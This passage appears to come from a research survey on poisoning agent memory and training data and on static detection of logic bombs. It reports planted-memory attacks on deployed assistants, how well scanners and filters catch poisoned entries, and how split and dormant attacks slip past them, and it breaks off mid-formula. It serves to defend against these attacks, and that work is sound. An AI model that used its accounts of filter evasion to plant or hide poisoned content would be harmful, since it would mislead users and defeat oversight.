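Sessions that come after the planted entry can weaken it too. Wang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code a biased rule for ranking options, then had it do four unrelated sessions of work. Among cases where the agent had initially retained the rule, the share of decisions that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 as the model and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each model, nine cases that had followed the rule when tested immediately did not follow it after four sessions. Another three followed it only after the four sessions, so a rule that fails its first test may still work later.

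Tasks affected by a stored rule often look normal. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, agents that had retained a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In 56% of later tasks, on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no odd behavior such as looping or contradicting itself. These rates exclude cases where the agent never retained the rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made retention easier than it would often be in practice.

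### Cases in deployed assistants

The largest published set of real attempts comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts in links sent by email, meant to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses rather than criminal groups, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. If an attempt works, the trigger is a later question on the company's subject, and the payload is a biased recommendation.

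Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its Copilot assistant now filters known injection patterns and separates the user's instructions from outside content. In several cases, previously reported behavior no longer occurred. Users can also view and delete what Copilot has saved.

In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed a similar weakness in Google's Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how a malicious document led Gemini to save false facts about its user, including an age of 102. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, and users can delete the entry, although the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) describes the corruption as permanent.

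Google rated both the likelihood and impact as low. According to Fudzilla, Google reasoned that an attacker would first have to trick someone into summarizing a malicious document, and that memory has a limited effect on a session. Google left open whether it would fix the problem. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before it saves anything.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants, including lasting memory poisoning. The researchers used only their own accounts. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers for injected instructions.

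Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful laboratory attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These are not typical rates, because the researchers chose attacks that already worked, but they show that the weakness exists outside a simulation. None of these accounts documents a loss to a real user.

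### How entries spread

An agent with memory saves something new after most sessions, and a planted entry can affect what it saves. Suppose an entry tells the agent to forward invoices to an outside address. When the agent forwards one, the memory system records the session, which creates a second entry that looks like ordinary precedent. A backdoor in fixed weights, by contrast, does not spread as people use the model.

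*MemoryDojo* uses "persistence" to mean retrieval of the original entry and "propagation" to mean retrieval of a copy of it. Of the sessions that retrieved a plain payload, from 18% (with Graphiti) to 40% (with A-MEM) retrieved at least one copy. Most of the sessions that retrieved a copy also retrieved the original. Deleting only the original would still have left the payload in the agent's context in every session that retrieved a copy.

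The benchmark may understate the problem for some products. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes to the memory system, so that the system does not save old entries again. A product without this precaution would probably make more copies.

A memory system can weaken or strengthen a planted entry when it rewrites it. Mem0 stored the plain payload in only 61% of runs, possibly because it extracts short facts from each session and drops the rest. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents sometimes saved a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. The agents relied on the claim less after researchers edited the notes. A system may also condense several entries into a general lesson, which can give planted content higher priority in later searches.

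Some agents turn records of past tasks into reusable procedures and later derive new procedures from those. In one study that Lin and colleagues review, removing the harmful original procedures restored little of the agent's lost performance. Removing both the originals and everything derived from them restored more of it, but not all.

Deleting every memory derived from a source can erase much of what an agent has stored. LinEra, another system in the survey, records which parts of a conversation were visible when the agent wrote each memory, and deleting one part makes every memory that depends on it unreadable. When the agent summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversational turns erased 73% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the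 derived memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

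## How well does static scanning find logic bombs in software?

A logic bomb's condition is an instruction in the program, so a defender can look for it before it is met. But people sometimes find a logic bomb only because nearby code has caused problems.

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. Some of his code ran endless loops that crashed servers. Another piece checked whether his account in the company's user directory was still active, and locked out all users if it was not. The lockout began when the company put him on leave on September 9, 2019, and it affected thousands of users around the world. A judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025.

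The loops led engineers at the company, Eaton, to Lu. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* recounts from a court filing that the engineers were trying to fix the crashes and traced them to Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access. The same server held the code for the lockout.

In the other case, a security company found the code before most of its trigger conditions were met. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages on NuGet, a public registry of reusable code for Microsoft's .NET platform. They appeared in 2023 and 2024 and had 9,488 downloads. Most of them check the date whenever a program using them queries a database. After a fixed day in August 2027 or November 2028, each query has a 20% chance of shutting the program down. A program that makes 100 queries a minute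 would last about three seconds on average.

Unlike the others, one package, for software that controls industrial machines, causes crashes from the start and stops in June 2028. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also makes most commands to the machine fail without an error message, a delay long enough for a quick test to miss these failures. The malicious part is about 20 lines among thousands that work as advertised. An AI scanner made by Socket, Pandya's employer, flagged this package, though that is a vendor's account of its own product. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that NuGet has since removed all nine packages from its registry. Programs that already include them still contain the malicious code, and neither of the later dates has arrived.

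### How a static detector works

In 2016, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope*, described a scanner for logic bombs in Android apps. Their opening example is a navigation app for soldiers. After a fixed date, it asks its server for a long route instead of the shortest one. Reading the phone's location and contacting a server are both normal for a navigation app, so a scanner that looks for unusual permissions or data transfers would find nothing wrong. Running the app before that date wouldn't reveal the problem either. TriggerScope therefore concentrates on the condition and pays less attention to the action. It works in five steps:

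1. Recover what each condition compares. Compiling the app reduces the date check to a test of whether some number is zero. TriggerScope traces the number back through the program, with labels such as "current time" in place of actual values, until it has a readable condition such as "the current time is after December 22, 2016". This technique is called symbolic execution.
2. Work out which conditions control each block of code.
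3. Keep the narrow conditions. These compare the current time with a constant, test whether the phone is inside a fixed area, or match a text message against a fixed pattern. A game that does something every few seconds does not qualify.
4. Check whether the condition guards a sensitive action. The list covers Android operations that require a permission, plus operations on files.
5. Discard patterns that are clearly harmless, such as comparing a stored time with zero to see whether anyone has set it.

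Step 2 needs some logic. Let $q$ be the condition for reaching the route-finding code at all, and $p$ the date check. The request for the long route runs when $p \wedge q$ holds ($p$ and $q$ are both true), and the request for the short route runs when $\neg p \wedge q$ holds ($q$ is true and $p$ is false). The app displays a route in either case, so the display code runs when

$$
(p \wedge q) \vee (\neg p \wedge q) = q .
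$$

The simplification removes the date from the condition. Without this step, all the code after a date check would appear to depend on the date, and the scanner would raise many more false alarms.

Fratantonio and colleagues' definition of a trigger combines steps 3 and 4. A condition $p$ is a trigger if

$$
\text{suspicious}(p) \;\wedge\; \exists F \,\bigl[\, \text{sensitive}(F) \wedge \text{controls}(p, F) \,\bigr],
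$$

that is, if $p$ is narrow and controls some piece of code $F$ that does something sensitive. The control can be indirect. If the date check only changes a stored setting, and a later condition reads that setting before sending data, TriggerScope follows the connection.

### The original results

Fratantonio and colleagues tested the scanner on 9,313 apps from Google's app store that they presumed to be benign, and on 14 malicious ones. Each additional step reduced the number of false alarms:

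| Steps in use | Benign apps flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find conditions on time, location or text messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Keep only narrow conditions | 462 | 4.96% |
| Keep only those that guard a sensitive action | 117 | 1.26% |
| Discard clearly harmless patterns | 35 | 0.38% |

The scanner caught all 14 malicious apps. Three existing tools did much worse on nearly the same apps. One that classified apps by the permissions they requested missed 8 of the 14, and one that used machine learning on their system calls missed 11. A tool for tracking leaks of private data flagged 69% of the benign apps.

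But 14 apps are too few to establish a detection rate. A scanner that caught only 80% of logic bombs would still catch all 14 about 4% of the time. Also, only three of the apps were real-world malware. An outside team wrote the other 11 for a US defense research program.

Some of the false alarms exposed real security problems. RemoteLock, an app in the benign set, lets people lock and unlock their phones by text message with a keyword they choose. TriggerScope detected that it also accepts one long, fixed string, which Fratantonio and colleagues used to unlock a locked phone. Another app, MyRemotePhone, sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it the right words. Fratantonio and colleagues counted both as false positives because the apps came from the benign set.

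TriggerScope looks for conditions that depend on time, location or text messages. The date checks in the NuGet packages are of this kind, although TriggerScope reads only Android apps. Lu's condition falls outside its scope because it depends on the status of a user account. Fratantonio and colleagues consider new kinds of input easy to add in principle, but each one requires engineering work and new tests against benign apps. TriggerScope also can't fully analyze code that an app loads while running, or detect a decision made on a remote server.

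### The same method on half a million apps

Fratantonio and colleagues could not share TriggerScope, so Samhi and Bartel rebuilt it from the published description for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (2021). They ran their version, TSOpen, on 508,122 apps. It finished about 80% of them within an hour each, taking 21 seconds on average. It flagged 99,651 apps, and 98% of the triggers it reported involved time.

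The estimated false positive rate is between 17.2% and 24.6% of all the apps analyzed. The lower figure includes only alarms on apps that no antivirus engine on the VirusTotal service flagged as malicious.

Samhi and Bartel then tried to find out why their rate was so much higher than 0.38%. They collected 11,338 benign apps by the original criteria, and TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them. Changing the time limit, the age of the apps or the method for tracing calls between functions made little difference. Two changes did bring the rate down to about 0.3%, and both made the scanner ignore a great deal:

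- Scanning only the code in the app's own package left out more than 93% of the code in some apps.
- Removing sensitive methods from the list at random worked only after more than 11,500 of the 12,755 were gone, or over 90%. TSOpen then missed between 70% and 95% of a set of malicious apps, compared with 46% using the full list.

Those miss rates are for malware in general. Some of the malicious apps may have contained no logic bomb, so the miss rate for logic bombs alone could be lower.

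Much of the trouble came from the list of "sensitive" methods. The one found most often behind a flagged condition puts text on the screen, and opening a file and writing to a log also ranked near the top. In one run, 15 methods accounted for 81% of the suspected logic bombs. Removing the 68 most frequent methods was enough to reach the low rate, but some frequent methods matter, such as reading a phone's unique identifier, which is a common step in stealing data.

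Even a rate of 0.3% means a lot of alarms on a collection of this size:

$$
0.003 \times 500{,}000 = 1{,}500 .
$$

Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand and, using TSOpen's reports, found the malicious code in under two minutes on average. At two minutes each, 1,500 alarms would take 50 hours to check and the 99,651 actual alarms more than 3,300, not counting the time needed to decide difficult cases. An app store could manage the 50 hours. But if 1 app in 1,000 contains a logic bomb and the scanner misses 70% to 95% of them, it would find 25 to 150 of the 500 bombs, and about 2% to 9% of its alarms would be correct.

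It isn't clear why the two versions differ so much. The original list of benign apps is lost, and TriggerScope's developers could not run their tool on the new list. They read the replication and saw no significant problem with it. TSOpen also found the expected triggers in the three malicious apps they shared. One of these apps sends spam to the owner's contacts on a date in May 2011, and TSOpen found another trigger in it that deletes data when a certain text message arrives. Samhi and Bartel think the original must have used at least one filter that the paper does not mention, to skip code libraries that many apps share. That seems likely, since harmless checks in common libraries produced more than 40% of TSOpen's suspected triggers on the benign apps. In practice, this method's false positive rate is likely to be closer to 17% than to 0.38%.

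### Why harmless and harmful conditions look alike

Many ordinary features are structured like logic bombs. TSOpen flagged the TrackMe app for comparing the date with a fixed number, a check the app uses to end a free trial. TriggerScope flagged an app that shows a welcome message when the phone is at Yamagata Station in Japan. Fratantonio and colleagues point out that the same kind of check could start an attack when a soldier enters a war zone. A widely used library for scanning payment cards also looks suspicious because it stops trying to open the camera after a set time.

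The action does not always show whether the code is malicious either. MyCarTracks, which TSOpen flagged, lets people track a device by sending it a text command, and people install it for that purpose. MyRemotePhone also answers a text with the phone's location, but it answers strangers too. Other apps with this feature check who sent the message, and a careful analyst can find that check in the code. But the code does not record what the owner agreed to. The Exam Tool app helps students cheat by making a phone vibrate in a pattern when a friend sends a coded text. Samhi and Bartel classed it as benign because it does not harm the phone's owner, but an exam board might consider it harmful.

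They published TrigDB, a collection of 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 benign apps with similar triggers, to help others work on this problem. They conclude that analyzing triggers is not enough and that someone still has to recognize malicious code, the difficult task that TriggerScope was meant to make less important.

### Searching for unusual branches

*Difuzer* looks for branches that are unlike those in ordinary apps, instead of relying on a fixed definition of a suspicious condition. It starts from 1,285 Android methods that return information about the device, its stored data, its connections or its location. It tracks where that information goes and picks out every condition that depends on it. These conditions involve far more than time, location and text messages. For instance, some malware checks the phone's model name to see whether it is running on an analyst's simulated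 phone.

The tool then describes each branch with nine features. They include the number of sensitive methods the branch calls, whether it uses the values that the condition tested, and how many of its functions the app uses nowhere else. Another feature measures how different the two sides of the branch are:

$$
D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},
$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sensitive methods that each side calls. If one side reads the location and sends it away while the other does nothing sensitive, the sets have nothing in common and $D = 1$. If both sides call the same methods, $D = 0$. A statistical model trained on 10,000 branches from benign apps learns which combinations of features are normal, and the tool flags those that fall outside.

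On 10,000 malicious apps, excluding library code, this step reduced the average number of suspect branches per app from 14.6 to 0.24. *Difuzer* reports 99% precision in finding "suspicious hidden sensitive operations", a wider category than logic bombs. The researchers examined 102 of the flagged apps by hand. They found an operation that looked suspicious for that kind of app in 101 of them, but a logic bomb in only 30.

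All 102 of those apps were already known to be malicious. The tool also flagged 3.5% of benign apps, about the same as the 3.4% of malicious apps it flagged when it included library code. At that rate, it would raise about 17,700 alarms on 500,000 benign apps. An alarm is therefore almost no help in deciding whether an app is malicious, and the researchers did not design the tool for that task. An alarm does help an analyst who already suspects an app decide where to look.

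*Difuzer* also compares its tool with a reimplementation of TriggerScope, which found only 2 of the 30 confirmed logic bombs. Of the 102 apps flagged by TriggerScope that the researchers checked, 97 were false alarms and 5 contained a real logic bomb. *Difuzer*'s tool caught 2 of those 5 and, in the same apps, 5 others that TriggerScope had missed. Each tool finds logic bombs that the other misses, so an analyst would find more by using both. Nobody knows how many both tools missed, because there is no complete list of the logic bombs in these apps.

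### Language models as reviewers

Unlike the rule-based scanners, a language model can read a program's documentation and function names as well as its code, so it might be able to judge whether a hidden action fits the program's purpose.

The largest recent test, *MalTotal* (2026), looked for malicious code of every kind. It used language models to scan about 120,000 code repositories and flagged 1,553. Human reviewers rejected 502 of these, about a third, and confirmed 564 malicious repositories that nobody had reported before. False alarms were about 0.4% of all repositories scanned, close to TriggerScope's original rate, but a far larger share of the alarms were correct. Most of the rejected repositories were remote administration tools and system monitors, so language models also wrongly flag legitimate software that does the same things as malware with the owner's permission. The scan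 does not show how many logic bombs the models missed, because reviewers checked only the flagged repositories.

Compiled programs are harder to read than source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents compiled programs without the source code, along with Ghidra, a standard tool for analyzing such programs. Their benchmark, BinaryAudit, has 33 tasks and includes time bombs and other hidden functions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when the benchmark was published in February 2026, with a success rate of 49%. It has since dropped to second of the 26 models ranked in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, where Claude Opus 4.5 scores 37%. Quesma, which runs the benchmark, adds that Claude Opus 4.6 often flagged safe software as dangerous. These scores are from early 2026, and newer models probably do better.

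Reviewers can also save work by checking only what has changed. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents LILY, a tool that checks individual changes and new releases for backdoors. In ten programs where a release changed between about 1,600 and 2.1 million lines, LILY's reports pointed to between 1 and 12 lines, and every report included code that revealed the backdoor. LILY requires an earlier version that the reviewer trusts, and signed packages can help establish who published that version, but not whether it is safe.

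Static scanning is useful for investigating a particular program. It is much less reliable for confirming that a whole app store is free of logic bombs, because the scanners with few false alarms either miss many of them or have miss rates that nobody has measured.

Static scanning works as well as it does because a logic bomb in software has an explicit branch, which a scanner can find and check against a list of sensitive actions. Android's permission system supplied most of that list, and the results depended heavily on what the list included. With 12,755 methods on it, TSOpen flagged code that displayed text on a screen, and with a tenth as many it missed most of the malware. The branch is more dependable than the list. The date checks in the NuGet packages were as readable when their author published them as they will be in 2027, so a long delay, which defeats ordinary testing, gives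 a static scanner more time to find them.

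## Does scanning text work for training data and agent memory?

A training example or memory entry is easier to read than a compiled program, but an inspector learns less from reading it. Neither needs to contain an explicit branch, and there is no fixed list of sensitive sentences comparable to Android's list of app permissions. For example, an assistant might normally remember a colleague's new email address, and the note would read the same whether the address belongs to the colleague or an attacker.

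Scanning text works fairly well when the poison carries a visible sign, such as an odd repeated string or an explicit command to the agent, but badly when the poison looks like an ordinary fact or example.

### The same filters on obvious and plausible poison

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on both sorts of training data. One compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. The other is a language model that reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and then removes every example that matches them. On a known backdoor dataset whose trigger is a made-up word, both filters caught every poisoned example. The word filter raised no false alarms, while the language model flagged 6.0% of the clean examples.

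The researchers' own poisoned datasets consist of short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. Models trained on them come to favor a target such as the United Kingdom, which the examples never openly praise. The word filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of these examples, and the language model flagged 0.1% to 1.2%. On clean data, the word filter flagged 3.6% and the language model 7.8%, so a flag was almost useless as a sign of poisoning. Even when the researchers told the language model the target and the method, it found at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1, trained on the data that remained after that filtering, named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers about its favorite things.

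These detection rates partly reflect how the datasets were built, because they include only examples that the same judge model had passed in an earlier check. The attack also needs a large share of poisoned data. Its strength depended on that share, unlike the strength of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. In a version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. Mentioning Ronald Reagan then made the models more likely to name Catholicism as their favorite religion, and filtering did not remove the effect. The attack is a realistic danger for a company that buys a fine-tuning dataset, but much less so for one that gathers text from the whole web.

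Plausible poisoned content can sometimes be detected. On another poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, the word filter found nothing, but a language model given a description of the poisoned content found every example. A real defender would rarely have such a description.

### How developers filter web text

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, mainly to improve quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives the number of documents left after each step:

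| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code and layout | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | Blocked sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-deduplication | Pages that differ only slightly, such as in a header | 9.8 billion |
| Passage deduplication | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |

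A small classifier trained on examples of good answers and ordinary web pages then scores each remaining document for quality. The developers use the scores to choose documents for the final training mix.

Deduplication would reduce 250 copies of one poisoned page to a single page, but it would not remove 250 differently worded pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found both cases in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. One website used a trap for AI crawlers that served the same few pages under many addresses, and its 179 archived pages contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers faulty text and code, writes a new page for every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different.

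Quality classifiers can catch poison that is badly written. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes undisguised poisoned texts, all of which an off-the-shelf classifier rated low quality. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that rewriting removed the effective part of unnatural poison, including text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. The finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model is based on a gibberish payload, which ordinary processing has a fair chance of destroying.

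Well-formed poisoned text passes filters at about the same rate as clean text. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filtering steps used for StarCoder2, a code model. Human reviewers had found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed but not whether it is correct.

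Results for Poison Fountain's text varied more. Three public pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. Most removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A low survival rate can therefore result from the text's format rather than from detection of the poison. One pipeline's quality classifier passed 42.6% of the poisoned text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

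Poison Fountain inserts mistakes rather than triggers, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on its output. But they also tested three published backdoor datasets, and the pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

The work on computational propaganda gives similar evidence for the filters behind Olmo 3. Its researchers simulated web pages with planted comments. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of the remainder passed the language filter, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality filter:

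$$
0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 5.5\% .
$$

Deduplication made no difference. The filters barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones. They removed almost 95% of the poisoned pages and about 93% of the same kind of page with its original comments. They score whole documents, so a short comment on a good page has little effect on the score. The researchers suggest removing comments before filtering, or comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. Comparing copies is the closest equivalent here to checking only the changed lines of a program.

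### Looking for outliers

Another approach is to look for examples that a language model finds surprising. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, perplexity is

$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),
$$

so a rare string in the middle of a normal sentence raises it. A related method trains a model briefly on the data and removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that the model learns the ordinary examples first.

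Both methods can fail because poisoned data is sometimes more predictable than clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested them on poisoned data of the kind developers might use to improve a model's benchmark scores. Flagging 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned examples, but a perplexity filter with its false positive rate capped at 5% caught only 2.80% in one set and none of those whose trigger depended on meaning rather than wording.

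The loss filter did even worse. Its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others. Random ranking would score 0.5. On the two tasks with a score of zero, the ranking was exactly backward, so a defender who removed the examples with the lowest loss would have found all the poison. This reversed rule doesn't carry over to other attacks. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where the payload was a refusal to answer, removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison. Removing the other half would have eliminated 52%, about the same as removing a random half.

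More elaborate detectors haven't solved the problem for text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied three anomaly detectors to questions, answers and question-answer pairs, and most combinations of detector and input found no poisoned examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested four guardrail models on agent training data. The models missed most of the poisoned records, except in one dataset where one model caught 69.3% of them. Even then, more poison remained than the smallest amount that had produced a backdoor.

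The best recent result is for multimodal data, which combines media such as images and text. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 datasets, with a false positive rate of 5.4%. Three other filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% on average. Multimodal data may be easier to check because a filter can compare a caption with its picture, which isn't possible with text alone.

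### Tracing behavior back to its examples

Influence methods start from a model's behavior and look for the training examples responsible. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that influence functions estimate how an output would change if developers added or removed one example, without training the model again. In the standard form, the influence of example $x_i$ on some measure $f$ of the output is

$$
I(x_i) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_i, \theta).
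$$

The first factor describes how the output changes when the weights change, and the last describes how the example pushes on the weights. $H$ is the curvature of the total training loss, which accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights.

To find poisoned training examples this way, an investigator would set $f$ to the probability of the payload when the trigger is present. Influence methods are therefore useful after an incident, when someone has seen the payload and has a prompt that sets it off. They are little help in finding an unknown trigger, and they require a calculation for every training example checked.

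Scoring examples one at a time can also miss backdoors that depend on how examples combine. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small poisoned set may fail to produce a backdoor by itself but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Without the clean examples, the model may not learn that the trigger matters. An auditor who trained a test model on only the suspicious examples could therefore clear them by mistake.

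### A few hundred documents among billions

If 250 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents were poisoned, that would be about 1 in 39 million. Someone who read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an even larger collection, with 97 billion web documents left after removing exact copies.

If a filter for web text worked as well as TraceGuard does on multimodal data, it would flag 246 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with about 524 million clean ones. An investigator looking for the poison would have to go through more than two million clean documents for each poisoned one. But a developer who only wanted a safe model could delete everything the filter flagged, which would remove 5.4% of the data and leave four poisoned documents. That loss is small compared with the 96% of their starting data that Olmo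 3's developers had already discarded.

False alarms therefore matter much less for pretraining data than for software, where someone has to check each one. Pretraining still lacks a text filter that flags plausible poison at a higher rate than clean documents.

A large language model might scan text better than today's filters, but it would take a lot of computation. In training, each token goes through a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. If a model of the same size read the final training text once, it would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for training. Olmo 3's developers replaced even their topic classifiers with simpler ones to save time. The scanning model would also have to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output and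 measured their agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

### Filters for agent memory

An agent's memory is small enough for a model to check every new entry, so cost is less of an obstacle. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested how well such checks work. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones across tasks such as email, web browsing and running code. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

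MPBench defines "attack success rate" as the share of cases in which the agent saves the planted instruction or something equivalent, whether or not it ever acts on it. Its "retrieval success rate" covers only those saved cases, and is the share in which the agent's response to a related request in a later session reflects the instruction. A language model judged both, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The table calls the two measures "saved" and "followed":

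| Planted content | Visible sign? | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | Yes | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | Yes | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
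| False fact | No | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | No | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Unsafe reusable procedure | No | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of attacks on Hermes worked from start to finish, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved notes into the model's context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent decides to search.

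Dash and colleagues then tested four filters made to detect prompt injection, meaning text that tries to give an agent orders. They also retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning:

| Filter | All attacks caught | False positive rate | Visible-sign attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
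| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, was the best of the original four detectors. It detected 67.67% of attacks overall but only 42.50% of those that used plausible content, so its overall rate depends on the mix of attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless content more than twice as often as attacks.

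Retraining had mixed results. It made CommandSans much more usable by cutting its false positives from 45% to under 9%, but PromptArmor got slightly worse. PIGuard caught more of the plausible attacks but fewer of the obvious ones, and it produced more false positives. Every version missed more than half of the plausible attacks. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because these filters look for instructions and a false fact doesn't contain any.

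An agent's rules for saving memories can matter more than the filter. With no filter, false facts were saved and later followed in about 27% of cases on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. If PromptArmor caught 42.5% of false facts, and was equally likely to catch those that would have worked and those that wouldn't, Hermes's rate would fall only to about 16%. MPBench does not measure how many useful memories OpenClaw's cautious rules exclude.

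Scanning can detect some poisoned text that an attacker has tuned to match particular searches. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) presents a filter for document collections that AI systems search. The filter hides the words that matter most to the search and tests how well a language model can predict them, since tuned text tends to contain unlikely words. It consistently caught more than 90% of poisoned documents. A false sentence in ordinary wording would contain no unlikely words for the filter to detect.

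### Entries that are harmless alone

A filter that reads one entry at a time can also miss a message split across several. One note might say that a company has a second supplier, another that this supplier is faster, and a third that it has a certain address. Each note would be useful if true, and the agent orders from the wrong firm only after retrieving all three.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared such split attacks with two other kinds in 1,227 cases on ten models. Direct attacks put the harmful content in one entry. Dormant attacks use an entry that matters only in a certain situation, such as when the user prepares a monthly report. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's final response matched the attacker's goal, which Gao and colleagues call the behavioral corruption rate:

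| Defense | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model judges each entry before saving | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Several defenses combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

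The consistency check stopped about 90% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. These defenses barely affected the agents' ordinary work, except for the standard perplexity filter, which cut accuracy on clean tasks from 94% to 61% and stopped few attacks.

Gao and colleagues describe both split and dormant attacks as blind spots for checks made before an entry is saved, but their results support this more strongly for split attacks. The language model judge reduced split attacks by only 57%, compared with 75% for dormant attacks and 73% for direct ones. A dormant entry often states its condition in plain words, so a reader can flag it before the condition holds, while no single entry in a split attack contains anything to flag.

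Splitting has a cost for the attacker, because every piece has to get through. If a filter independently stops each of $k$ entries with probability $d$, the whole set survives with probability

$$
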